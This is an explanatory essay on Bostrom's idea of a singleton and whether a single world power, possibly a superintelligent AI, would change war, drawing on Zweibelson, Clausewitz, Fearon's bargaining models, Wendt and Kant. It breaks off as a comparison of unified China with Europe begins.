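# The singleton: how a single world power could change war and human existence

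## What a singleton is, and what would count as changing the rules of war

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which no rival inside or outside it can threaten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, set out the idea to help think about humanity's long-term future. A singleton could be an elected world government or an all-powerful machine, among other forms, but nobody has yet built one. The idea interests students of war because wars between states need more than one state. A world with one supreme power might be free of such wars, or might have violence of some other kind. The military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, argued that a singleton is among the few developments that could change what war is, and perhaps human existence with it, whereas new weapons change only how people fight.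 "Changing what war is" lacks a definition as clear as Bostrom's for "singleton", and military writers disagree about whether anything could do it.

### Two powers and many forms

Bostrom took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member. His singleton has at least two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

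The definition leaves open who or what holds these powers. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a superintelligent machine, meaning one that greatly outperforms human intellect in virtually all domains of interest, if it was strong enough that nobody could thwart it. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, he would count those values, together with the people who hold them, as one agency.

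A moral code that enforces itself might also create a singleton, one without a government. The code would require its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people followed it and could check who else did, outsiders would be worse off staying out, so they would join from self-interest. The result would be a singleton if everyone joined and the code prescribed enough to coordinate the behaviour of world society as a whole.

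A singleton does not have to be heavy-handed either. It could contain many independent people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise interfere so little that its inhabitants hardly noticed it.

According to Bostrom, all these forms can solve global coordination problems, in which every party would gain from acting together but none can rely on the others to do so. His first example is arms races. Two states would both be richer, and no less safe, if neither built new missiles, but each fears that the other will build them, so both do. A singleton could forbid the missiles and check that nobody cheats.

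By definition, a singleton can stop any threat to itself, so there could be no war that it might lose. Its subjects could still kill each other if it chose not to stop them. A world dictator, for example, might let two provinces fight so long as neither could attack the capital.

### What falls short of a singleton

A hegemon, the strongest state in a world of states, is not a singleton, because the others can still arm or combine against it. An empire with independent neighbours fails for the same reason. Zweibelson lists some of the nearest approaches in history, among them the Tokugawa shogunate, which controlled Japan for more than two centuries, and the British Empire. Both eventually gave way. The United Nations is much further off: it cannot tax anyone or redraw a border on its own authority, and Bostrom mentions it only as a limited form of world government. Even a real world government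 would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. (Zweibelson writes in a note that Bostrom did not consider such colonies, but he did, as part of the definition.)

People also confuse the singleton with the technological singularity. A singleton is a distribution of power, while a singularity is a period of very fast change, and either could occur without the other. Bariiev (2025), in *The Singularity Warfare*, traces the idea of the singularity to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke of accelerating progress approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge tied it to the creation of greater-than-human minds, and Ray Kurzweil popularized it.

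Superintelligence is also different from a singleton, because it is a level of ability. If ten rival governments each had a superintelligent machine, the world would still be multipolar, with several independent powers at the top. A world republic run by ordinary people would be a singleton without superintelligence. Zweibelson accepts the distinction and says that a superintelligent individual is not automatically a singleton, but in most of his article he uses "singleton" to mean a superintelligent AI that has taken control. When he writes that a singleton would transform war, it is often unclear whether the transformation would come from there being only one power or from that power being smarter than everyone else.

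### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls the question open but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not.

One of Bostrom's reasons is that people have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances and international bodies, a trend that would end in a single unit if it continued. He also expects better surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence to make central control easier. A group that gained a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) could use that lead to stop others from catching up. People may also come to want a singleton if the problems that only a singleton can solve become more pressing. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of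 world wars, and Bostrom thinks another catastrophe could lead to further political integration.

The historical trend looks like the weakest of these. The European empires broke up in the same century that the United Nations was founded, and UN membership has risen from 51 states to 193. Whether political units are getting larger depends on what one counts. Bostrom himself says that cryptography may make it harder to form the kinds of singleton that rely on strong central control.

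Much of the weight seems to rest on the word "eventually", together with his suggestion that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable. He does not do the sum, but it is short. Suppose that in each century there is a chance *p* that a singleton forms, and that no singleton ever dissolves. The chance that none has formed after *n* centuries is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero however small *p* is. With *p* at 1 per cent, a singleton becomes more likely than not after 69 centuries. The sum fails if singletons can break up, as the great empires did. It also fails if *p* itself falls fast enough over time, as it might once people live too far apart for anyone to rule them all. (The political scientist Alexander Wendt, who thinks a world state inevitable, relies on a different mechanism.)

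### Zweibelson's test

Zweibelson is a retired US Army infantry officer who directed a strategic innovation group at US Space Command when he wrote his article. He starts by complaining that people in defence call almost any new weapon "game-changing". If one takes the metaphor seriously, something changes the game only if it alters the rules both players share, whereas a better weapon helps one player win under the existing rules.

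Zweibelson sees the rules of war as shared beliefs. He distinguishes the natural world from a second layer of reality that people create and maintain together, which includes money. The giant stone currency of the Yap islands and the Iraqi dinars with Saddam Hussein's face on them still exist as objects, but they lost their value when people stopped treating them as money. He argues that war belongs to this second layer too, because humans invented it, and that it could die out as a concept, as old currencies and religions have.

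Puranen and Kukkola (2025), who compare Chinese and Russian debates about military AI, also treat at least the idea of warfare in this way. They define a "paradigm of warfare" as a socially constructed conception that a state or group of states shares. But the comparison with money has an important limit, because a banknote becomes worthless once the people around its holder refuse it, whereas a neighbour can still invade a country that has stopped believing in war. To end war, everyone would have to stop believing in it, or somebody would have to restrain those who still did. A singleton might restrain them, but then force would bring about part of the change that Zweibelson attributes to belief.

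The other half of his test is strong emergence. A property is emergent when a whole has it and its parts do not. Zweibelson takes his definition from Jochen Fromm's 2005 paper *Types and Forms of Emergence*, which sorts emergence into four types. Strong emergence, the rarest, produces structures that nobody could reduce, even in principle, to the laws of their parts. Zweibelson's examples are the origin of life and the "cognitive revolution" of some 60,000 years ago, when humans began to think in abstractions. Nothing before such an event is enough to explain what comes after it. He holds that a development changes the game of war only if it is strongly emergent.

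| Type of emergence | Can one predict it? | Fromm's examples | Zweibelson's placing of other developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Yes | The working of a clock | None |
| Weak | In principle | Flocks of birds, liquids, fads, changes in social norms | Aircraft carriers, drones, hypersonic missiles |
| Multiple | No, or the system is chaotic | Animal coat patterns, stock markets, scientific revolutions | Nuclear weapons, computers |
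| Strong | Not even in principle | A leap to a new evolutionary system | Life, the cognitive revolution, potentially a singleton |

Most weapons clearly don't change the rules of war. Aircraft carriers replaced battleships as the dominant weapon at sea, and hypersonic missiles may replace carriers, but each time an opponent can respond with new tactics, a new strategy or a different view of the risks. Drones move the operator out of danger but otherwise leave the contest unchanged. Nuclear weapons come closer to changing the rules, but Zweibelson says the bomb "was still a tool". People decided whether to use it, and in his view deterrence has held partly because those people share a human outlook on life. He thinks a superintelligent singleton might change the rules because it could take that decision away from humans and pursue its own goals.

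Strong emergence is a demanding standard. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose distinction Fromm follows, calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is surprising but could in principle be deduced from the lower level, and strongly emergent if it could not be deduced even in principle. According to *From the origin of life to pandemics* (2022), a review of emergence in complex systems, strongly emergent phenomena would require new fundamental laws of nature, and some hold that only weak emergence matters to science. *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020), however, finds strong emergence in both those fields. Since scientists disagree about whether strong emergence occurs even in physics and biology, it is an unreliable standard for judging changes in war.

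Zweibelson invokes strong emergence mainly because human beings could not comprehend what a superintelligent singleton was doing. But a process can follow from rules even when an observer cannot understand it, as a game of chess does when a dog watches. If someone with enough computing power could work out a machine's conduct from its program and circumstances, its effect on war would be weakly emergent, even if it baffled everyone living through it. Zweibelson's example of strong emergence, the wetness of water, is also hard to reconcile with his source, since Fromm lists liquids under weak emergence. Fromm puts changes in social norms there as well, and scientific revolutions under multiple emergence, so even if war did die out as a belief, that would not by itself be a case of strong emergence.

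### The doctrine that war's nature never changes

Armed forces commonly teach a distinction that rules out Zweibelson's claim. The nature of war is what stays the same in every war, and the character of war is how people fight in a given age. UK Land Power's *The Bleeding Edge of Battle (Part I)* (2025), a commentary on the war in Ukraine, describes the nature of war as human societies pitting their wills against each other, amid fear and friction, with each side seeking a strategic edge. These terms are still in use. The director of the Modern War Institute at West Point wrote in an introduction to the institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) that the *character* of war is evolving rapidly.

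The distinction rests on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832. He defined war as an act of violence to make an opponent do our will, and described it as a trinity of hostility, chance and rational subordination to policy. Modern Diplomacy's *How Emerging Technologies Are Redefining the Future of Warfare* (2025) quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who concluded that if the nature of war changed, war would become something else.

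That makes the doctrine true by definition and also less of an obstacle. Suppose a singleton ended organised violence for political purposes. Gray could say that war had kept its nature and stopped happening, and Zweibelson would describe the same outcome as the singleton having transformed war.

A bolder version of the doctrine forecasts that war's nature will stay the same even with superintelligent machines. In *Exploring the Future Operating Environment*, a paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project in the United States, Keith Dear (2024) puts "The Unchanging Nature of War" first among the things he expects to hold from 2035 to 2050. He argues that war is about changing somebody's behaviour, and that even the atomic bombs of 1945 mattered for their effect on the minds of Japan's leaders. If both sides had superintelligence, he expects that each would try to make the other's machine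 conclude that further fighting was not worthwhile, and that chance and friction would persist.

Dear assumes, though, that AI will remain "the servant and not the master", to which he gives a 95 per cent chance, and that rival states will still exist. A singleton would have no rivals, and if it were a machine, it would have no human master either. Ahmad (2026), who defends Clausewitz against the idea that AI will replace generals, also treats war as fundamentally a human endeavour. A machine singleton would call that assumption into question.

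James Mattis, a former US secretary of defense, has publicly doubted the doctrine. C4ISRNET's *AI makes Mattis question fundamental beliefs about war* (2018) dates his remarks to 17 February 2018, on a flight home from Europe. According to the official transcript, the Department of War's *Press Gaggle by Secretary Mattis En Route to Washington, D.C*, he first gave the textbook answer that the character of war is a chameleon, while its nature is a mixture of courage, fear, technology and much else. He then said that because of AI he was "certainly questioning my original premise" that the nature would not change, but that he had no answer yet. His reason was that if war ever ran wholly on automatic pilot and "we're all spectators", it would no longer serve a political purpose. In Clausewitz's terms, war would lose its tie to policy.

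Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, applies that kind of check to the whole definition, supposing machines that are both superintelligent and conscious. Instead of fighting, two machine commanders might agree on a battle's likely result and each destroy its own forces to match. A machine that attacked with no purpose of its own would cause a disaster rather than a war. War also needs parties who understand each other as opponents; people do not wage war on cats, for example. Compagnoni concludes that conflict among such machines would be a new thing with its own nature, and that their part in human wars could make one or two elements of the trinity irrelevant. Compagnoni acknowledges that this is speculation, but asking which element would become irrelevant is still more useful than arguing about war's "nature" as a whole.

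### Three views of what war is

Clausewitz's account is also only one of several. The mathematician and game theorist Anatol Rapoport distinguished three views of war in his long introduction to the 1968 Penguin edition of *On War*. The political view, which he ascribed to Clausewitz, treats war as a rational instrument of national policy, something like chess. The eschatological view treats war as a drama that ends with a final conflict and then a world without war, as in Christian ideas of Armageddon or the Marxist idea of world revolution. The cataclysmic view, which Rapoport found in Tolstoy, treats war as a fire or an epidemic that happens to people and serves little purpose.

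Each view suggests a different hope for a singleton. If war is a game between states, a singleton removes the players. If war is a fire, a singleton acts as the fire brigade. On the eschatological view, a singleton is the world after the last war. This hope is dangerous because a contender (a power trying to become the singleton while it still has rivals) could treat it as a reason to start that war.

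In *Fighting to Win*, a hostile review in *New Left Review*, Brewster (1969) attributes the cataclysmic view to Rapoport himself and accuses him of misreading Clausewitz. Brewster argues that Clausewitz was a theorist of war, not of international relations, and that a civil war can fit his theory as well as any other. Brewster has a political motive, which is to get revolutionaries to learn from *On War*, but the objection is a good one, because if war does not have to be between nations, merging the nations does not abolish it.

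### A plain test for the cases

To judge whether a development changes the rules of war, we can ask whether it removes a cause of war, changes who decides on war, or changes what people take war to be. These questions work better than the terms "nature" and "game-changing", which have proved too vague to settle particular cases.

The first possible change is to the causes of war. States live in what scholars of international relations call anarchy, the absence of any authority above them. A state that expects no rescue has reason to arm and sometimes to strike early. An authority able to protect everyone would remove that reason, though grievance and greed would remain. Ordinary reasoning about incentives explains this change without appealing to strong emergence.

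Who decides on war is easier to observe. Today governments decide, and new ships or missiles don't change that. A singleton could move the decision to a world parliament, a dictator or a machine. Giving it to a machine would be the most drastic of these changes, but people could still describe the handover of authority and trace its causes.

What people take war to be is the hardest to measure, and Zweibelson's argument about belief is strongest here. Nuclear weapons show that the answer to one question can change while the others stay much the same. They removed no quarrel between states and left the decision with governments, so they change little on two of the questions. But they persuaded many people, Rapoport among them, that war between great powers had become a catastrophe for both sides and was no longer a sensible instrument of policy. Nuclear weapons therefore partly meet the test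 used here, though they fail Zweibelson's outright. Such a change of mind would count as weak or multiple emergence in Fromm's scheme.

A singleton could therefore meet all three conditions without being strongly emergent. To establish strong emergence, one would have to show that nobody could have deduced the outcome, however much they knew about people, institutions and machines. It is hard to see what evidence could show that about something that does not yet exist.

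## A world state formed by consent

The mildest singleton would be a world government that nations agreed to join. Its supporters have usually promised that it would end war. Whether it could depends on why wars happen, especially on whether they happen because nobody enforces agreements between states.

### Why states fight when war wastes resources

War kills people and destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what stops them. He found it incomplete to say, as Kenneth Waltz's *Man, the State, and War* (1959) does in a familiar answer, that wars occur under anarchy because nothing prevents them. The lack of a world police force explains why a state can attack, but not why it would choose a destructive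 way of settling a dispute over a peaceful one.

He imagined two parties dividing $100. They can bargain or fight. Fighting costs each party $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

In general, suppose A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cause losses of *a* to A and *b* to B, measured as shares of the prize. Any division that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is better for both sides than war. This range has width *a* + *b*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Fearon assumes only that the sides can divide the prize, that they do not enjoy gambling, and that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is.

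One reason rational leaders can still miss the deal is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and each gains by exaggerating them. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. But it could not use this knowledge in the negotiations, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. Japan attacked after Russia conceded little.

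Deals also fail because of commitment problems, in which a party cannot make a binding promise about what it will do later. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without an effective sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Repeated dealings do not help, because whoever is killed cannot retaliate.

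Fearon also allowed for prizes that cannot be divided, such as a throne. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that disputes over such prizes are commitment problems too. Two claimants could draw lots with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the war's destruction. But neither can be sure that the other would accept losing the draw.

### A war that an enforcer would prevent

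A small example shows how a commitment problem leads to war. A and B dispute a prize that yields 100 a year. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war costs each side 10. If the prize lasts only one year, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war, so they have no reason to fight.

Now suppose the prize lasts four years, a war settles who gets all the remaining income, and A's chance of winning rises to 0.9 after the first year. If B fights at once, it expects 40 per cent of 400, less 10, which is 150. If B waits, it can get at most the whole 100 in the first year. After that, A can dictate terms and will leave B only as much as B would expect from war. That is a one-in-ten chance at the remaining 300, less a cost of 10, which is 20. B therefore gets at most 120 by waiting, so it attacks at once.

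A would promise B more to avoid this, but B knows that once A is strong, it will gain by breaking the promise. An enforcer that guaranteed a 60/40 split in all four years would solve the problem.

| Outcome over four years | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first year | 230 | 150 |
| Peace without an enforcer, at its best for B | 280 | 120 |
| An enforced 60/40 split | 240 | 160 |

Neither side in this example misjudges the other or likes fighting. As Fearon points out, a declining state like B may start a war because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, though Fearon doubts that this fear alone would have caused the First World War.

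The table follows Fearon in letting A dictate the later terms. Powell instead considers the most that A could credibly offer. In the second year war is worth 260 to A, so A will not accept less. B can then get at most 40 from the last three years and 140 in total, so it still attacks. Powell's general rule is that peace breaks down when one side's war value rises by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. Here A's war value rises by 30, from 230 to 260, and peace saves only 20.

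The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning rose more gradually, to 0.7 in the second year, 0.8 in the third and 0.9 in the fourth. In the second year B could still demand 80, the value to it of going to war then. A could prevent war by giving B enough of the first year's income, since that income of 100 plus the later 80 exceeds the 150 B could expect from fighting at once. The two sides would stay at peace without an enforcer. A world authority is therefore most useful when power is shifting fast.

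An enforcer would also remove some related causes of war. As with the gunslingers, no peace can hold without outside help when striking first brings a large enough advantage. Fearon thinks this rarely causes a war alone but makes other disputes harder to settle. Territory can create a similar difficulty. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. A reliable guarantee of the rest of Finland's territory might have made it safe to give them up. Powell adds that a state may fight because maintaining its defences for ever would cost more than one attempt to destroy the threat. If it could trust an enforcer to protect it, it could disarm instead.

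Hidden information would be harder to deal with. States would still bluff, though mostly in front of judges, as companies do in lawsuits. Some groups would misjudge the enforcer, or fight it knowing they would lose. Fearon mentions that the Chechens, a small people, may have fought Russia to build a reputation for being hard to subdue. He also sets aside two causes he thinks are important in practice: irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while others suffer the losses. A world court might deter the second kind with the threat of prison.

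### Hobbes's common power and the difficulty of building one

Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for an enforcer in *Leviathan* (1651). Without a government, he argued, even the weak can kill the strong, so nobody is safe. He concluded that people are better off obeying a common power that can punish those who break the peace. Hobbes did not extend the argument to states, which are harder to destroy than people are to kill.

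Nuclear weapons may have removed that difference. The political scientist Daniel Deudney compares states before the nuclear age to billiard balls and states today to eggs. Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, takes up Deudney's argument but doubts that fear is enough to produce a world state. Nuclear powers can deter one another, as they did in the Cold War, and may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. Hobbes's argument also works better for governments that already exist, because people who do not trust each other enough to disarm may not trust each other enough to create a common power. That power's soldiers and police would also be armed, so someone would have to protect them from one another.

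The four-year example shows how serious this difficulty is. In the first year A would accept an enforced 60/40 split, because 240 is better than 230. A year later, the remaining three years of the split are worth 180 to A, while war against B alone would be worth 260. A will break away unless the enforcer can make that war worth less than 180. So the enforcer must be able to defeat or punish A when A is at its strongest, and A must agree to this in advance.

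A strong state has even less reason to agree, and its rivals may distrust any scheme it proposes, as the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. A world state could solve the commitment problem between its members, but they would first have to solve much the same problem to create it.

### Wendt's five stages

Wendt thinks that fear will take states only part of the way to a world state, and that the desire for recognition will take them the rest. Following the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, he argues that people and groups want others to accept them as having rights and a standing of their own. People sometimes risk their lives for this. He distinguishes "thin" recognition, which is equal legal standing, from "thick" recognition, which is respect for what makes a person or nation special. A world state would have to guarantee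 only thin recognition, and struggles over thick recognition would continue under law.

In Wendt's view, unequal recognition does not last. People who lack it resist when they can, and holding them down takes a lot of resources. Even a master gets little satisfaction from his slave's respect, because he regards the slave as worthless. When two parties recognise each other as equals, they begin to think of themselves as a "we". Meanwhile, anarchy pushes states to copy one another's best weapons, so war between equals becomes more and more destructive. Together these pressures move the world through five stages.

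| Stage | What states accept | What comes of it, according to Wendt |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | No duties to one another | Conquered peoples rebel, and equals exhaust each other |
| Society of states | Each other's sovereignty, though limited war is still legitimate | Wars become costlier, and citizens do not want to die in them |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
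| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Members can leave and rearm, so recognition depends on their goodwill |
| World state | A common authority over organised violence | Stable, apart from outside shocks |

The stages are logical steps, and the world may skip some or slip back. In 2003, Wendt guessed that a world state would take 100 to 200 years, and he put a question mark after the figure. He repeated the guess in a talk at Hiram College, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt, 2015). He says that his theory does not depend on the guess.

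Life in this world state might look familiar. Wendt follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining a state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, so his world state would have to control only that. Countries could keep their own schools, cultures and taxes. They could even keep their armies, if they used them only with the world authority's permission. Politics would continue too, since people would still have crime, poverty and pollution to argue about.

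A world state this modest might not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because its authority might not be supreme. It would leave taxes to its members, and a member with its own nuclear weapons could threaten it. These same features make Wendt's proposal easier to accept.

Wendt also uses "inevitable" in a weaker sense than the word suggests. He compares the world to a puppy, which will grow into a dog unless something kills it, and he grants that an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse could prevent a world state. His evidence includes an estimate that there were about 600,000 independent political units thousands of years ago, compared with fewer than 200 today. He also cites the European Union and the growing habit of asking the United Nations to authorise the use of force.

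Decolonisation reversed the first of these trends, but Wendt also counts it as support for his theory, because peoples have to win recognition before they can merge as equals. He says that if the Axis had conquered the world, its empire would either have broken up or granted its subjects equality, and history would have continued towards a world state. If mergers and break-ups both support the theory, and Wendt gives no deadline, it is hard to see what evidence could count against it.

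In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, the political scientist Vaughn Shannon (2005) argued that Wendt had abandoned his own school, constructivism, by calling a world state inevitable. Constructivists hold that world politics depends on ideas and identities that people can change, and Wendt was famous for writing that anarchy is what states make of it. For a constructivist, Shannon argued, a world state is possible, but history may also move backwards. Treating the outcome as inevitable distracts from the choices and conditions that might bring it about.

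In his reply to Shannon, Wendt argued that thinking in terms of an end-state makes people aware that their everyday actions help or hinder the outcome, gives them hope of a world state, and encourages the belief that groups, like individuals, can decide their own fate. These are reasons to find belief in an end-state useful, but they do not show that it is true. Wendt had already conceded in 2003 that people might use the belief to justify war against those who refused to go along.

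Shannon's objection is most convincing for the last stage. Wendt himself calls the great powers probably the greatest hurdle and asks what they would gain by joining. He answers that dangerous weapons will spread to small states and terrorist groups, and that weaker countries will federate against the strong, until staying outside a common legal order becomes the riskier choice. That could happen, but a threatened great power might also strengthen its defences or attack its challengers, and the theory gives no reason to expect it to submit instead.

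In 2015 Wendt added a moral argument. Supporters of democracy believe power should answer to the people it affects, and liberals believe nobody may kill the innocent. Yet a sovereign state can decide by itself that foreigners are a threat and bomb them, without giving the victims a vote or their families redress. His example was the Iraqis who died after the American invasion of 2003. He compared them with bystanders in an American city, whose deaths in a military raid on a gang would cause a scandal. He expects this contradiction to push a world of democracies towards a common authority over violence.

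This argument assumes that nearly every country will have become a liberal democracy. Wendt also made it at an optimistic moment, saying in the same talk that major war between states was "almost impossible". Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program told NPR (2026) that by 2025 there were more conflicts between states than in any year since the data begin in 1946. Wendt was speaking of roughly equal powers, and most of these conflicts were small. But the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) includes renewed violence between India and Pakistan among them, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

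### Kant's league and the federalist answer

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that reason required states to leave their lawless condition, as individuals had, and form a world republic. Because states did not want this, he proposed a league of free republics instead. The league would grow over time and its members would keep the peace, but it could not coerce them.

Kant also feared what a single world power would become. He wrote that laws lose their force as a government extends over more territory, and that a "soulless despotism" then destroys the seeds of goodness and finally collapses into anarchy. He was glad that differences of language and religion kept nations from merging. The collapse of a world state would bring back war, and until then its tyranny would be worse than a national one, because its subjects could not flee abroad and would have no free neighbour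 to show them another way to live.

Wendt answers that technology now lets a government project force anywhere on the planet, which was impossible in Kant's day. He also argues that a despotic world state would not last, because it would leave its subjects' desire for recognition unsatisfied. That is little comfort to the people living under it, and it assumes that they could eventually overthrow it. His best reply is that the present system is already despotic towards foreigners, since powerful states can kill them without answering to anyone. People who have suffered foreign bombing may find this persuasive, but citizens of safe and well-run democracies have more to lose from a bad world government.

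Kant's league avoids despotism but cannot hold A to the 60/40 split once A is strong. The European Union, which has common laws but no army of its own, has the same limit. When Britain left in 2020, it kept its armed forces, and nobody tried to stop it. A league can let members leave this way, but a world state that let a nuclear power do so could not still claim to have ended anarchy.

World federalists think that a government can be strong enough to keep the peace without being despotic if its constitution divides and limits its powers. Their movement flourished in the 1940s. The most detailed plan came from two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). They proposed revising the UN Charter so that all nations disarmed under inspection and a world police force took over their security. They limited how many of its recruits could come from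 any one nation, so that no country could turn it into its own army. The world authority would have the powers needed to prevent war, and nations would keep the rest. Scholarly interest has since revived, and *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes a field divided between supporters of a formal world state and supporters of something looser.

The worked example shows how limiting the enforcer's powers could help keep the peace, by reducing what a side gains from controlling it. Suppose that the enforcer exists, that B receives 40 in the first year, and that A's allies are about to win control of the enforcer for the other three years. If they can then take everything, peace is worth only 40 to B. Fighting at once is still worth 150, so B fights. But if the constitution reliably prevents anyone in office from cutting B's share below 37 a year, peace is worth at least 151,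 and B has no reason to rebel.

A constitution would reliably constrain a world state only if someone could enforce it against that state. In stable democracies, courts and elections do this, usually with the help of soldiers who would refuse an illegal order. If a world federation left its members armed, they could also resist tyranny by force, but they would be able to start a civil war.

The opposite choice has its own danger. Suppose the enforcer disarms B so thoroughly that a revolt has less than a 2.5 per cent chance of success. With 400 at stake, the expected gain is then below 10, which is less than the revolt would cost. B would put up with any share at all, even nothing. The same strength that made peace secure would leave B with no protection except the constitution, and this is close to the despotism that Kant feared. (Carl Schmitt, Alexandre Kojève and Hannah Arendt had a different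 worry, about what people would become in a world without enemies.)

### Wars inside the state

Most armed conflicts today are already fought inside states. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts a conflict as "state-based" if a government fights on at least one side and at least 25 people die in battle within the year. There were 65 such conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946 (Siri Aas Rustad, *Conflict Trends*, 2026). Only eight were between states, though that was twice the number in 2024 (PRIO, *Conflict trends* overview). The other 57 (88 per cent of the total) were between a government and an armed group, usually inside one country and sometimes with foreign troops involved.

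The share is quite different when measured in deaths. Pettersson told NPR that the war between Russia and Ukraine caused about 62 per cent of the deaths in state-based conflicts. Rustad puts those deaths at about 153,000, so the war would account for about 95,000 of them. UCDP also recorded about 14,500 deaths in fighting between non-state groups and 76,500 in attacks on civilians, with Sudan accounting for most of the recent rise. In total, organised violence killed about 245,000 people. A world authority that had kept Russia and Ukraine at peace would have prevented roughly two-fifths of these deaths, and most of the rest had little to do with wars between states.

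Nearly all of the 57 internal conflicts took place in countries that already had a government, so a common enforcer is clearly not enough. A supporter of the world state could fairly reply that many of these governments are weak, and that civil war is rare in rich and well-run countries. The figures therefore count against a weak world state, though not against every possible one. A world state that formed by consent and left national armies in place would probably begin weak.

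The United States is a sobering precedent. Its founding states joined by consent, under a constitution that divided power and left them with their own militias. In 1861 Southern states seceded, and the war that followed killed more Americans than any other. Wendt reassures his audience by comparing national armies under a world state to the National Guards of the fifty American states. But the National Guards sit beneath a federal army far stronger than all of them, and the federal government gained much of its authority over the states by winning that war. Consent created the union and force kept it together. (China and Japan, where unification came largely by conquest, also had repeated internal revolts.)

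Powell explains why bargains fail inside countries as well as between them. Rival factions have to divide the benefits of power year after year, and none of them can credibly promise to be fair once it is in power. If power is about to shift quickly, the faction that stands to lose may launch a coup or a rebellion while it still can. After several years of civil war, the two sides usually know each other's strength well, but they may still fail to settle because neither can trust the other to honour an agreement.

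Civil wars also tend to last longer than wars between states. Powell cites figures showing that 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. These figures cover different periods, and nobody knows whether wars within a world state would follow the same pattern. Still, a world state that turned some wars between countries into civil wars could reduce the number of wars without shortening them.

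Wendt accepts that violence would continue, but says that a world state would treat it as crime. This would change who may lawfully decide on war and how people understand war, but it would matter less to people under attack. If Russia had invaded Ukraine under a world state, the world authority would have called the invasion a crime and then had to decide whether to send troops against a member with thousands of nuclear warheads.

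## China and Japan under one ruler

Nobody has ever lived under a singleton, but many people have lived under a ruler who controlled nearly all the world they dealt with. Unified China and Tokugawa Japan are two well-recorded cases, and they show what happened to fighting, and to the people who fought, after one power had beaten its rivals.

China and Japan under one ruler are only partial analogues of a singleton. Outsiders always existed, and they eventually helped bring down both orders. Control was also much weaker than Bostrom's definition requires. China's emperors could not properly supervise their own tax collectors in distant provinces, and the shoguns, Japan's military rulers, let some 260 lords keep their own armies and revenues. For most of this history, no message travelled faster than a horse or a ship. Unity may therefore have failed in these countries for reasons that would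 not apply to a later singleton.

### The Qin conquest and its collapse

In 221 BC, after more than two centuries of war among the Chinese states, the kingdom of Qin conquered the last of its rivals, and its king took the title of First Emperor. According to Dincecco and Wang (2018), in *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run*, the new government set out to unify the country by abolishing feudal titles and appointing officials to run the provinces. It also imposed one script, one currency and one set of weights and measures, and even standardized the length of cart axles.

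The dynasty lasted fifteen years. The First Emperor died in 210 BC, and a group of conscripts rebelled the next year. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, they rebelled because rain had delayed them on their way to a frontier post and the penalty for lateness was death. But Sima Qian wrote under the dynasty that replaced Qin, and Qin laws unearthed in 1975 punish late labourers only with fines. Rebels then revived the conquered kingdoms, Qin surrendered in 206 BC, and a civil war decided who would rule next. The conquest had stopped war between the Chinese states for about twelve years.

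The Han dynasty reunified China in 202 BC, and later dynasties did so again after periods of division. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) report in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that a single authority ruled the land from the Mongolian steppe to the South China Sea for 1,008 of the first 1,800 years AD. The periods of division became much shorter after about 1300. Chinese historians often credit this unity to institutions such as the civil service examinations, which weakened the great local families and gave the emperor obedient officials.

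### War in China and in Europe

Western Europe makes a useful comparison, because it is almost as large as China proper and no state has held it together since Rome.

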